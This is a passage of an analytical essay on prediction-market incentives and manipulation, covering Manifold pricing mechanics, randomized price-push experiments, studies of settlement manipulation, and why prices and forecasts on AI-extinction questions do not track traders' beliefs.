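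### What rank prizes do to honest forecasts

Play-money sites often motivate people with rankings. Rankings can discourage joke trades, but they can also make honest forecasts a losing strategy.

Suppose two forecasters are competing for a single prize, which goes to whoever has the lower total squared error. One leads by 0.2 with one question left, and both believe the chance of the event is 80%. If the leader answers 80%, the possible errors are:

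- event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

If the event happens, the rival can't catch up, because even a perfect answer would gain only 0.04. The rival can win only if the event doesn't happen and they answered below 66%, which keeps their error under 0.44. Answering 40% gives the rival a one-in-five chance of the prize, while an honest answer gives them none. The Brier score rewards honesty when people want the best possible score, but not when they only want to beat someone else.

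In a market, the same incentive can make longshots too expensive. Suppose a trader has 1,000 mana, needs 5,000 to top this month's rankings, and believes an event has a 15% chance. If "yes" is priced at 20%, spending everything on it loses 250 mana on average but gives a 15% chance of reaching 5,000. Spending everything on "no" gains about 6% on average but can't bring the total above 1,250. A trader who cares only about first place will therefore buy the overpriced "yes". The leader may also copy rivals' trades to protect the lead, which adds no information to the price.

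Gambles of this kind usually fail over hundreds of questions, so careful forecasters tend to rise in the rankings. Short contests are more vulnerable to such gambles. Manifold ranks its users by monthly earnings, so a sound bet on AI in 2045 helps a trader's ranking this month only if the price moves before the month ends. People who care about the rankings therefore have little reason to work on distant questions.

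Experimental evidence doesn't show the expected harm, though. In a field experiment for *Predictive Power of Markets*, a University of Karlsruhe thesis, Luckner (2008) compared three ways of paying people in play-money markets: a fixed amount, payments based on rank within their group, and payments in proportion to the value of their holdings. Prices in the rank-based group correlated most closely with how often events happened. Luckner found it somewhat surprising that rank prizes seemed to beat proportional payments.

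Correlation is a limited measure of accuracy because it shows whether events with higher prices happen more often, but not whether the prices match how often the events happen. Suppose events priced at 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% happen 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. The correlation is perfect, yet events priced at 30% happen only a third as often as their price implies. Rank prizes could therefore raise the price of unlikely events without lowering the correlation. The experiment still suggests that competition can motivate people at least as well as small payments tied to profit.

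Luckner's thesis also studied play-money markets on the 2006 football World Cup. Traders showed substantial biases, but the prices were as accurate as professional bookmakers' odds. As with NewsFutures, traders could look up those odds.

### Do Manifold users care what mana is worth?

The clearest evidence that mana's financial value matters is the rush to donate before its tenfold devaluation in 2024. Rasooly and Rozzi found that the value of gifts to Manifold's most popular charity fund rose more than 200-fold and the number of donations rose more than 100-fold, so a few unusually large gifts can't explain the surge. Manifold later extended the deadline for donating at the old rate to 15 May, and by 16 May its users had raised a total of $316,000 for charity.

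The surge does not prove that users traded carefully to earn mana. A person may bet for fun all year and still rather give a charity $100 than $10. Rasooly and Rozzi quote a successful trader who mentioned charitable giving as a motive but also called doing well on the site "somewhat of a badge of honour".

Researchers could use Manifold's devaluation of mana, its play money, to test whether money improves accuracy. If it does, Manifold's errors should have grown after April 2024, when the reward for correcting a price fell by 90% but the rankings remained. Researchers would need to compare similar questions from before and after the change, and leave out the weeks around it, when people may have sold shares to raise mana for donations. Questions that also ran on Metaculus would help show whether events had become harder to predict.

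Mana may still have some financial value. *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026), which used Manifold data collected in April 2026, describes it as a currency that users can donate to charity.

Manifold briefly ran cash markets, which offered a larger reward than its play-money (mana) markets. Rasooly and Rozzi tried to manipulate prices in both, and the results were broadly similar.

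## How easily can a market with few traders be moved?

Rasooly and Rozzi could afford to change hundreds of prices because small Manifold markets cost very little to move. At the site's early exchange rate, about a dollar could raise a price from 50% to 55%. How long the new price lasts depends on the other traders, who can profit by reversing a bad trade but often leave much of the price change in place.

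### The cost of a five-point move

Manifold's automated market maker holds a reserve of *y* "yes" shares and *n* "no" shares. On questions that open at 50%, it follows the constant-product rule, which means that every trade leaves *y* × *n* unchanged. The price of "yes" is

*p* = *n* ÷ (*n* + *y*)

so "yes" becomes more expensive as the reserve of "yes" shares runs down.

Suppose the reserve holds 1,000 shares of each kind, which gives a price of 50%. A trader spends *x* mana on "yes". The formula turns this into *x* "yes" shares and *x* "no" shares, because one of each always pays exactly one mana between them, and adds them to the reserve. It then gives the trader enough "yes" shares to bring the product back to 1,000,000. That leaves 1,000 + *x* "no" shares and 1,000,000 ÷ (1,000 + *x*) "yes" shares. For the price to reach 55%, the ratio of "no" to "yes" shares has to be 55 to 45:

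(1,000 + *x*)² ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.55 ÷ 0.45

The solution is about 105 mana, which was worth roughly a dollar at the early rate and about 11 cents in donations after the 2024 devaluation.

The trader doesn't expect to lose all of this, because it buys 201 shares. If the event really has a 50% chance, those shares will pay 100.5 mana on average, so the expected loss is about 5 mana, or five cents at the early rate.

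For a move from any price *p*₁ to a higher price *p*₂, the rule gives

cost = √(*yn*) × [√(*p*₂ ÷ (1 − *p*₂)) − √(*p*₁ ÷ (1 − *p*₁))]

The cost of moving the price is proportional to the reserves. With 10,000 shares of each kind instead of 1,000, the move from 50% to 55% would cost about 1,055 mana. Other users' open offers add to the cost.

A low price is easier to raise than to lower. In a market where *y* × *n* is again 1,000,000 but the price is 5%, raising it to 10% costs 104 mana. Someone else would have to spend 1,359 mana on "no", thirteen times as much, to bring it back to 5%. If 5% was the right probability, that person expects to gain 31 mana, or 2.3% of the stake. Manifold uses a generalised version of the rule for questions that open at other prices, so the exact costs differ, but raising a low price still costs less than lowering it.

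### How long the pushes lasted

The formula gives the immediate effect of a trade. To find out what other traders do next, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly divided 817 Manifold markets into three groups between December 2023 and April 2024. They bought "yes" in one group until the price rose 5 percentage points, bought "no" in another until it fell 5 points, and left the third alone. They recorded the prices every hour for 30 days and again after 60 days.

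The trades opened a gap of 10 points between the average prices of the "yes" and "no" groups. Because markets were randomly assigned to the groups, news about the questions should have affected both equally, and any remaining gap was due to the trades. Rasooly and Rozzi measured reversion, the share of a price shock that later trades undo.

| Time since the trade | Gap between groups (percentage points) | Reversion |
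|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

All three gaps were statistically significant at the 1% level. The gap after 60 days is the least precise, because prices drift apart for many other reasons over two months, and the data are compatible with a gap of about 3 to 8 points. The estimate also includes 46 markets that had already resolved, where a trade could no longer affect the price. Without them, the gap was 5.9 points.

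These small markets had an average of 27 traders each when the experiment began, and automated trading programs that look for mispriced questions were active on the site. By comparison, the Manifold question on AI researchers' estimates of existential risk, described earlier, attracted 14 traders in all.

Prices reverted faster in busier markets. Rasooly and Rozzi split the sample by several measures of activity and compared reversion after one week. The *p*-value in the last column is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if busier and quieter markets did not really differ.

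| Characteristic | Reversion where it was high or present | Reversion where it was low or absent | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| Total trading volume | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |

All five differences are in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi predicted, but only the one for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. The measures also overlap, because markets with many traders tend to have more comments and volume. Since these characteristics weren't randomly assigned, the comparison can't show that adding traders to a quiet market would make it harder to move.

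Even in the busiest markets, much of the push remained after a week. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, which had 56 on average, 37% of the push had reversed by then. In the quarter with the highest trading volume, 46% had reversed.

### Why traders leave a push in place

Rasooly and Rozzi explain these results with a model in which traders have logarithmic utility and take turns adjusting their holdings. The basic version has 11 traders with 100 mana each and beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The reserve holds 1,000 shares of each kind. An outsider then pushes the price from 50% to 55%.

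Every trader responds by buying "no" shares or selling "yes" shares, which brings the price back down. But each extra "no" share increases what a trader stands to lose if the event happens, so cautious traders with limited funds stop before the price returns to 50%. In the simulations, they undid only about 40% of the push, even with unlimited time. With 61 traders, who have more money between them, the market undid 82%.

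Less of the push disappears when traders learn from the price. In the model, a trader who sees the price adopts a new belief:

new belief = *λ* × price + (1 − *λ*) × original belief

The learning rate *λ* runs from 0, for someone who ignores the price, to 1, for someone who accepts it completely. Suppose a trader with a learning rate of 0.5 originally believed the probability was 40%. At a price of 50%, the trader believes 45%. When the price rises to 55%, the belief rises to 47.5%. The gap between the price and the belief widens by 2.5 points, instead of the 5 points it would widen if the trader ignored the price, so the trader has less reason to bet against the new price.

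In the 11-trader market, long-run reversion falls from 40% when nobody learns from the price to 33% at a learning rate of 0.4, and to 16% at 0.8. If everyone accepts the price completely, the push is permanent. Disagreement lowers reversion less, from 52% when all the traders start with the same belief to 40% when their beliefs are spread across the whole range.

It is sensible for traders to learn from the price when others may know something, but a joke trade moves the price in the same way as one based on research. A second source of forecasts helps traders tell the two apart, which may be why prices reverted faster on questions that also appeared on Metaculus. Questions about distant AI risks have no track record, and traders disagree widely about the answers, so both parts of the model suggest that pushes would last longer on these questions.

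An expressive trader, who trades out of loyalty or for fun, can move the price as a manipulator does, but without planning to. Rasooly and Rozzi chose the direction of their trades at random, so their trades, like expressive ones, contained no information about the event. Other traders see the same change in price whatever the motive behind it, and they have the same reasons to reverse it or leave it.

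One difference is that expressive traders may keep pushing in the same direction. If a group's members raise a price by one point every week, and other traders undo a quarter of the accumulated error each week, the price settles 3 to 4 points too high. This estimate is rough because correction slowed after the first week in the experiment, which would make the error larger, while a more obvious error might attract more people to correct it, which would make it smaller.

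### The same test with dollars

Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment between December 2024 and February 2025 on 110 Manifold markets that used sweepcash, which traders could redeem for dollars. They raised half of the prices by 4 points and lowered the other half by 4, with no control group. They chose 4 points instead of 5 because their first paper was already circulating and a series of exact 5-point moves might have looked suspicious.

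The trades cost $15.72 each on average and $1,729 in total. The gap shrank from 8 points to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six, a 42% reduction. Manifold suspended most of these markets before they had all reached the seventh day.

Reversion was faster than in the main experiment, where it took a week to reach 25%. Traders may correct prices more readily when dollars are at stake, but the cash markets were also somewhat more active, which could explain the difference. Among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, reversion was 43% with sweepcash and 51% with mana. The follow-up was too small to detect a moderate difference, so money may still matter. It does show that a purchase costing about $16 can visibly affect a real-money price for most of a week.

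### What the experiments left out

Rasooly and Rozzi made a single push of a fixed size in each market. They think this understates how easily someone could manipulate a price, because a determined trader could push repeatedly and vary the amounts. Larger pushes might work less well, because traders may dismiss a jump from 10% to 60% as a mistake or a stunt, whereas a 5-point move leaves a price that still looks plausible.

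The main experiment also excluded questions that would resolve after the end of 2025, markets with fewer than 10 traders, and markets where moving the price 5 points in either direction would have cost more than 200 mana. The cost limit removed most markets priced near 0% or 100%, because lowering a price from 6% to 1% is very expensive under the formula. AI was the most common topic in the sample, with 103 questions. All were due to resolve within about two years, and Rasooly and Rozzi did not report separate results for them.

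The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence on whether a 3% price for an AI disaster by 2045 would recover from a push. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that markets with distant resolution dates may be relatively easy to manipulate. The cost of locking up money until the market resolves is another reason to think they may be.

### Why earlier studies were reassuring

Before these experiments, most researchers believed that prices recover quickly from manipulation. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, tested this at racetracks, where the odds depend on how much people have bet on each horse. He bet $500 or $1,000 on a horse, later cancelled the bet, and compared the horse with a similar one in the same race that he had not bet on. The bets visibly changed the odds and attracted slightly more money to the horse, but the net effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant.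 Camerer concluded that some bettors had treated his bets as information and others had not, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out.

Camerer withdrew his money, so the odds could stay distorted only if other people followed him. Rasooly and Rozzi left their bets on Manifold in place, so the price stayed distorted unless other people bet against them. The two results are compatible if most traders neither follow an unexplained trade nor bother to reverse it. Horse races also differ from Manifold markets in that they attract many bettors and end within minutes.

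Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied election betting, where traders did have to reverse the trades. On 15 October 2004, someone sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election on the TradeSports exchange that the price fell from 54 to 10 within minutes. Three minutes after the selling ended, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. After a smaller attack in September, the price took about 45 minutes to recover. This market had more than $15 million in trading.

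In 2000, one of the researchers made 11 planned trades on the presidential election in the Iowa Electronic Markets as an experiment, using a digit of the Dow Jones share index to decide which party to buy. He traded in the evening, when few people were watching, so that the manipulation would be most likely to work. Half of the average effect disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve.

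Iowa ran two linked markets on the election, one on who would win the popular vote and one on the candidates' vote shares. After the researcher traded in one market, the price in the other hardly moved, which suggests traders didn't mistake the trade for news. The second market also gave them a current estimate to compare with the distorted price, much as Metaculus does for some Manifold questions. When the researcher traded in both markets at once, the effect on prices lasted about a day.

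Rhode and Strumpf also examined newspaper reports of manipulation in New York election betting between 1880 and 1944. Prices usually returned close to their previous level within days. But when Rhode and Strumpf added state and city races to the presidential ones, prices were still above their earlier range five days after alleged Democratic manipulation. They infer that the effects of manipulation lasted longer in local races, which attracted less money.

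All the evidence from political betting comes from markets that Rhode and Strumpf describe as large and thick. The Iowa market had about a thousand active traders, compared with an average of 27 in the Manifold experiment, and anyone following a presidential election can consult polls. The Iowa experiment also included only 11 trades, so it could have missed a small lasting effect. It is good evidence that a busy market on a well-studied event recovers from a push, but it provides little evidence about a quiet market on a question that few people can assess.

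### Can manipulators make prices more accurate?

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that the possibility of manipulation can even improve prices. In their model, a manipulator is willing to lose money to move the price toward a target. Other traders know that a manipulator may be present but don't know the target. They expect to profit from the manipulator's bad trades, so they have more reason to research the question, and their research makes the price more accurate on average.

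In the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson says that a manipulator who buys more "yes" raises the price once the other traders have made their decisions. But he argues that when people expect manipulators, traders with good information are attracted to the market, which changes those decisions in advance. He limits this second claim to real-money markets that almost anyone can join and says it is not an absolute guarantee.

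The argument holds only if the reward is large enough to pay for research. In the 1,000-share market at the start of this section, reversing the move from 50% to 55% earns an expected profit of about 5 mana, or five cents at the early rate. The reserves would have to be 20,000 times as large for the same correction to earn $1,000. Manipulators therefore don't attract researchers to a thin play-money market in the way the model describes.

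Traders also need enough money to act on what they learn, and the model assumes their budgets are unlimited. Relevant information has to exist too, which is less certain for an AI catastrophe than for an election. Finally, traders have to suspect that a price move may be uninformed. If they mistake a joke bet for an expert's, they adjust their beliefs towards the price instead of betting against it.

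Laboratory experiments support the optimistic view in some settings. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, some traders tried to move prices to push observers toward particular forecasts, but this did not make the observers' forecasts less accurate.

*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) gave manipulators much more power. Eight ordinary traders each received a clue that was right two-thirds of the time. Without manipulators, the average price had a correlation of 0.69 with the best estimate possible from all the clues. In most trading rounds, the researchers then added one manipulator, who held a third of the money, knew the true answer and earned money only from observers' mistakes. The correlation fell to 0.02, and inexperienced observers did worse than random guessing.

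The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of their rounds, so opposing them was not reliably profitable, as Hanson and Oprea's argument requires it to be. The manipulators may have profited because they knew the true answer, which an expressive trader normally doesn't. Deck and colleagues also designed the experiment to favour the manipulators and ran only one session of each version. The experiment shows that a rich trader who doesn't care about losses can ruin a small market, but not how often this happens.

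One rich trader, or "whale", could easily hold a third of the money in a Manifold question. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated an election market with a whale whose beliefs were wrong. The price moved in proportion to the whale's share of the total funds, and took longer to recover when other traders followed the price or were slow to change their minds. It recovered because the simulated traders kept receiving new, noisy information about the true state of the election. Traders on an AI question that resolves far in the future would receive such information slowly, if at all.

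### Changing the outcome instead of the price

All of these traders tried to change a forecast. A trader can also try to change the event itself, or the measurement that decides the bet. If the attempt succeeds, the forecast does not revert, because the trader has made it come true.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports signs that traders moved the price of Bitcoin to win bets on Polymarket. The bets were on a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin is worth more at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. Someone who holds "yes" can therefore buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds, raise its price slightly and win the bet. After Polymarket launched the contract in February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the final ten seconds of each period. Part of the resulting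 price change disappeared within another ten seconds, which would not be expected if the traders had been reacting to real news.

Dai and colleagues classified the tenth of periods with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. In normal periods, a side with a 90% to 100% chance shortly before the end lost 1% of the time. In the periods classified as manipulated, such a side lost 34% of the time when the late trading went against it. Some large trades could have been genuine and still changed the result, but genuine trades would not explain why late trading jumped when the contract launched or why prices partly reversed afterwards.

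Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators. Over two months, these accounts made $8.2 million during manipulated periods, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in those periods. The accounts broke even the rest of the time. The researchers chose the accounts by their profits, so some of the owners may just have been lucky.

In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which soon covered the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then had a sixth of its previous effect on the result. The unusual late trading largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes no longer changed the winner more often than in normal periods. The suspected accounts' profits fell from $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change to $8,000 over 79 days afterwards. This drop is weaker evidence, because the profits of accounts chosen for good results would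 probably have fallen anyway.

Traders can't correct this kind of manipulation by betting against it. Someone who correctly judges a 95% chance to be right on the information available will still lose if another trader overturns the result. More traders and more money can make the problem worse by increasing what a manipulator can win.

Some AI questions have similar weaknesses. Kalshi's contracts on the best AI model depend on votes on the Arena website, so a trader could in principle profit by organising votes for one model. Averaging the ranking over several weeks would make a short campaign less effective, but it would not help on a Manifold question where the creator both trades and decides the outcome.

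## What do markets on human extinction from AI measure?

In June 2026, a Manifold question on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 had a price of 14% and 814 traders. If the answer turned out to be "yes", no one would be alive to collect the payout, so the price lacks the usual link to traders' beliefs and can't be read as a rough forecast the way an election price can.

### What each share is worth

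Suppose a trader puts the chance of extinction at 50%. At a price of 14%, 1,000 "yes" shares cost about 140 mana. If the question were about an election, the trader would expect those shares to pay 500 mana on average. But shares in extinction pay nothing if humanity survives, and if it doesn't, the trader won't be alive to collect. The trader therefore loses about 140 mana in every future they survive, however dangerous they think AI is.

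A thousand "no" shares cost about 860 mana and pay 1,000 if the trader survives. Someone who wants as much mana as possible in 2100 should therefore buy "no", even if they think extinction is almost certain. Their beliefs about extinction affect this choice only if they have other uses for their mana in the meantime. A trader who expects AI to kill everyone in the 2040s might rather spend 860 mana today than wait for a payout they don't expect to receive. That is a reason to stay out of the market, but not to buy "yes". If everyone traded for profit, nobody would hold "yes" to the end, and its price would fall towards zero.

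"Yes" holders could collect in a few unusual outcomes. Another Manifold question, on extinction from any cause by 2030, counts only biological creatures as human. A commenter pointed out that if everyone had moved their minds onto computers, the question would resolve "yes" and holders could still claim their mana, provided Manifold still existed. It seems unlikely that many people are buying at 14% because of such outcomes.

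### Why the price doesn't fall to zero

At a price of 14%, a "no" share costs 0.86 mana and gains 16%, but only in 2100, which works out to about 0.2% a year. By the earlier lock-up formula, a trader who could earn 5% a year elsewhere would have a reason to buy "no" only if the price were above 97%. Manifold has at times offered interest-free loans on bets, which make the wait less of a drawback but don't make "yes" worth buying.

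Raising a low price also costs less than lowering it, as the earlier examples showed. With the same 1,000-share reserves, a trader who lowers the price from 14% to 1% spends about 7,500 mana and makes a profit of about 300 if humanity survives. Another trader can bring the price back to 14% by spending about 300 on "yes". Both trades would cost more if the 2100 question had larger reserves.

One trader explained the problem in a comment on a different long-dated Manifold question. If the price is 2% and the question resolves in two years, a trader whose estimate is 1% can expect to gain only about 1% by betting "no", which isn't worth the trouble. A trader whose estimate is 3% can expect to gain 50% by betting "yes". When the price on an ordinary question is low, traders therefore have a much stronger incentive to raise it than to lower it. On an extinction question, the incentive to buy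 "yes" disappears too, so the price can stay wherever the last trade left it.

The 2100 market could therefore show 14% whether all its traders believed 14%, most believed 1%, or most believed 50%.

### Who would buy "yes"?

The long wait explains why traders don't correct the price, but not why it is 14%. Traders may have pushed the price down from 50% and stopped when the return no longer justified the wait. If so, the trading records should show mostly "no" purchases followed by long quiet periods, and the price should fall as the deadline gets closer. But anyone who bought "yes" must have had another motive.

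Some buyers may want to warn people, since a high price on a public page looks like a warning from a crowd. Raising the price can be cheap. The 300 mana in the example above was worth about 30 cents in donations after the 2024 devaluation. Advocates would probably concentrate on the most viewed questions and buy again whenever the price fell. The clearest sign of advocacy would be a trader who kept buying above the probability they had stated elsewhere.

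Other buyers may think the price is too low and be willing to lose mana to correct it. A member of Manifold's team defended an extinction market on similar grounds in 2023, arguing that people trading with play money can care more about finding the truth than about making a profit. The same person thought such a market would never work with real money. A trader who wanted the price to match their own estimate would buy "yes" when the price was below that estimate and "no" when it was above, and would give roughly the same estimate on Metaculus.

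Amusement is a third possible motive. Kendiukhov's list of related markets includes one on what AI will make of the universe after wiping out humanity and another on whether AI will resolve the relevant markets correctly. People who trade for fun would tend to buy occasionally and in small amounts in markets like these, with little regard for the price.

Resale is the only one of these motives that could be profitable. A trader can buy at 14%, wait for alarming news, and sell at 20%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who considers extinction highly likely, set up a Manifold question that people could trade this way, on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. Its rules cancel it in 2027 if people are still alive, so until then its traders are betting on how the price will move.

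The price was 21% on 27 September 2023, according to the title of a follow-up question listed by Accrue. By early 2025 it had fallen to about 13%, so someone who bought in September 2023 and sold at that point would have lost 38%. Part of the fall would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind, because less time was left for extinction to occur before the deadline. If the yearly risk were constant, 21% would have become about 17% by early 2025. In June 2026, the 21 traders on the follow-up question gave a 12% chance that the price would be above 21% in the third quarter of that year.

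Resale also can't support a price by itself, because each buyer needs someone to sell to later and the last buyer must want the shares for another reason. Resellers would be easy to identify from trading records because they sell after the price rises instead of holding their shares.

### Reports of whales

In 2024, a long-standing Manifold user who ranks reasonably well on both Manifold and Metaculus wrote that a few very rich traders were holding a handful of long-term markets at the levels they wanted. Many of these markets were about extinction from AI. The user thought the traders were almost certain to lose mana and accepted the loss because they believed it was right to draw attention to the risk.

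This is the most direct evidence of advocacy, but it is only one person's account. The user didn't name the traders or give the size of their holdings. Someone who spends heavily to keep a price at 15% may want to alarm people, or may believe that 15% is right.

The Manifold team member who defended these markets in 2023 gave a more mixed account. At the time, a market on extinction from AI before 2030 was priced at 25%. The team member worried mainly that the price might be inaccurate because a single user held so many "yes" shares. But they also saw a good amount of buying on both sides, and no huge standing offers that would have kept the price at 25%. Neither account includes trade records or an explanation from the traders.

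The volume on the 2100 question is consistent with a few rich traders dominating the trading. Its 814 traders had exchanged 4.2 million mana by June 2026, an average of about 5,200 each. The same creator's next most heavily traded question, on who would win the 2026 basketball championship, averaged about 740 per trader. But volume includes every purchase and sale, so traders who repeatedly bought and sold would also raise the average. A researcher would need to know who holds the shares to tell these two explanations apart.

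### Prices that can't all be right

Similar extinction questions on Manifold can have very different prices. In early 2025, they included the following:

| Question | Price |
|---|---|
| AI wipes out humanity before 2030 (Yudkowsky's question) | 13% |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2030 (another user's question) | 5% |
| AI wipes out humanity by 2060, 2080, 2100 or 2150 (four questions) | 12% to 13% each |
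| Humanity goes extinct, if someone develops superintelligence by 2030 | 32% |

The 8-point gap between the first two prices may come from the questions' different rules. People who buy "no" on the ordinary question get paid in 2030, while Yudkowsky's question will be cancelled before then. The two questions may also attract different traders. People who share Yudkowsky's views are more likely to come across his question, and they may be trading out of loyalty or because they know more about the risk, but we can't tell which from the prices.

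The prices for 2060 to 2150 are also odd because, read as probabilities, they put nearly all the risk before 2060 and almost none in the following 90 years. This could reflect the view, which some people hold, that humanity will either lose control of AI within a few decades or be safe. The same pattern would also appear if people used the same figure for the risk from AI on every question, without thinking much about the date.

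At one point, Manifold also showed a lower chance of human extinction by 2030 from any cause than from AI alone. This can't be right, because extinction from any cause includes extinction from AI. A commenter on the any-cause question blamed the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than a general one. Miao and colleagues found this fallacy in political bets. The commenter added that extinction questions reverse the usual rewards for accuracy.

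On most subjects, traders could profit from a contradiction like this. If the broad question is at 5% and the narrow one at 8%, buying "yes" on the broad question and "no" on the narrow one costs 97 cents and pays at least $1. With extinction, a trader who survives always loses the 5 cents spent on "yes", so it is better to buy only the "no". Profit-seekers can therefore remove the contradiction by pushing the higher price down, but they have no reason to raise the lower one.

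Contradictions also appear on Manifold questions where "yes" holders could collect. In early 2025, the market probability of an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people before 2029 was 56%, while the probability of one killing at least 1,000 was 55%, even though any disaster that meets the first threshold also meets the second. With fewer than 15 traders on each question, inattention seems enough to explain this contradiction, so inconsistent prices on extinction questions aren't strong evidence of advocacy either.

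### Metaculus has the same flaw

Metaculus forecasters don't bet money, but they can't collect points after extinction either. Under a squared-error score, a forecaster who reports a probability of *r* has an error of *r*² if humanity survives and receives no score if it doesn't. A forecaster who wants points should therefore report 0%, whatever they believe. Other scoring rules that normally reward honesty also favor 0% here.

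Metaculus encourages its users to give their true beliefs on these questions anyway, and many seem to do so, since the community forecasts are above zero. They still conflict with one another. In the comments on Manifold, one user multiplied five Metaculus forecasts together:

0.50 × 0.48 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.40 = 3.6%

The first two figures are the chance of an early form of general AI by the start of 2027, and the chance of superintelligence within three years after that. The third is the chance that the arrival of superintelligence goes badly. The last two are the chance that an AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people kills at least 95%, and the chance that the death of 95% of people leads to extinction.

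The 3.6% result covers this decade alone, but Metaculus gave only a 1.4% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100. The user warned against taking the 3.6% too seriously, because the questions don't fit together exactly. They also thought the true figure was higher, because the steps tend to happen together.

Two Metaculus forecasts from early 2025 are harder to reconcile. Forecasters gave a 7% chance that humanity would be extinct five years after the arrival of general AI, but only a 2% chance that AI would reduce the population below 5,000 by the end of the century. Both can be right only if general AI probably won't arrive by about 2095, or if most of the 7% comes from causes other than AI. Metaculus also gave about a 50% chance of general AI before 2030, which makes the first explanation unlikely.

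Other forecasts only appear to contradict each other. Metaculus forecasts once implied a 3.5% chance that the population would fall by 95% this century, but gave only a 0.5% chance of extinction. These figures are compatible if about one in seven such collapses kills everyone.

Lock-up costs can't explain these conflicts. The reward for answering 0% may have lowered direct forecasts of extinction without affecting forecasts of AI's arrival. But many forecasters probably never compare their answers to different questions.

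### Can a bet avoid the payoff problem?

Two people can bet on the end of the world if the optimist pays first, so that the pessimist can spend the money before the disaster. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan agreed to pay Yudkowsky $100, according to Econlib (2017). Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that doesn't share human goals ended the world by 1 January 2030.

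The bet is evidence that Yudkowsky meant what he said, but it is weak evidence of the exact probability he had in mind. He would return twice what he received, which would imply that he put the risk above 50% if he gained nothing from having the money in the meantime. But he had the use of it for almost 13 years, and paying back double over that time is like borrowing at 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who could earn 5% above inflation would benefit from the deal if they thought the chance of extinction was above about 6%. For someone who could earn only 2%, the figure is about 35%.

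Caplan writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that although Yudkowsky has many followers, nobody else tried to make the same bet with Caplan until Greg Colburn accepted one. This could mean that many people who say the risk is high don't believe it. It could also mean that they don't need the money, have never heard of the offer, or don't want to owe money for years.

### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the payoff problem in another way. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. For questions about dates after 2030, participants gave their own answer and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer.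 The organisers could score the predictions of others' answers straight away, and rewarded the participants who did best.

Hadshar gives the median forecasts on AI:

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
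| Fewer than 5,000 people are left, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

On near-extinction by 2100, the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. Manifold's price of 14% in June 2026 was almost five times the experts' median, though the comparison is rough. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some participants may have become more worried since.

The people who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of the risk themselves. Among the top fifth of each group, the median estimate for near-extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. This might be a reason to trust the lower figures, but the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters' better scores came from predicting each other's answers, perhaps because they are a small group who had often discussed forecasts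 together.

The scoring method doesn't fully ensure honest answers. It rewards participants for predicting what others will answer, but doesn't score their own answers about extinction. A participant could have exaggerated their own answer to support a cause and still scored well by predicting the others accurately.

There is some evidence that the most worried participants weren't knowingly exaggerating. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range AI forecasts. This mistake lowered their scores, so someone who was knowingly exaggerating would have had no reason to make it. It makes more sense if they sincerely thought the risk was high and expected others to think so too.

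The same people gave extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. Karger and colleagues think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when events were too far away to prove them wrong. Such a bias would affect what people believe, rather than lead them to misreport their beliefs. The pattern could also arise without bias, because someone can reasonably expect AI to be harmless for a few years and dangerous later. After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much.

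### Eight weeks of argument

Critics of the tournament suggested that participants hadn't spent enough time on the arguments about AI, so the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Eleven were sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with a knowledge of AI, whom the organisers expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The organisers found many of this second group through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

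The participants read background material, debated online, and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start and end, participants estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

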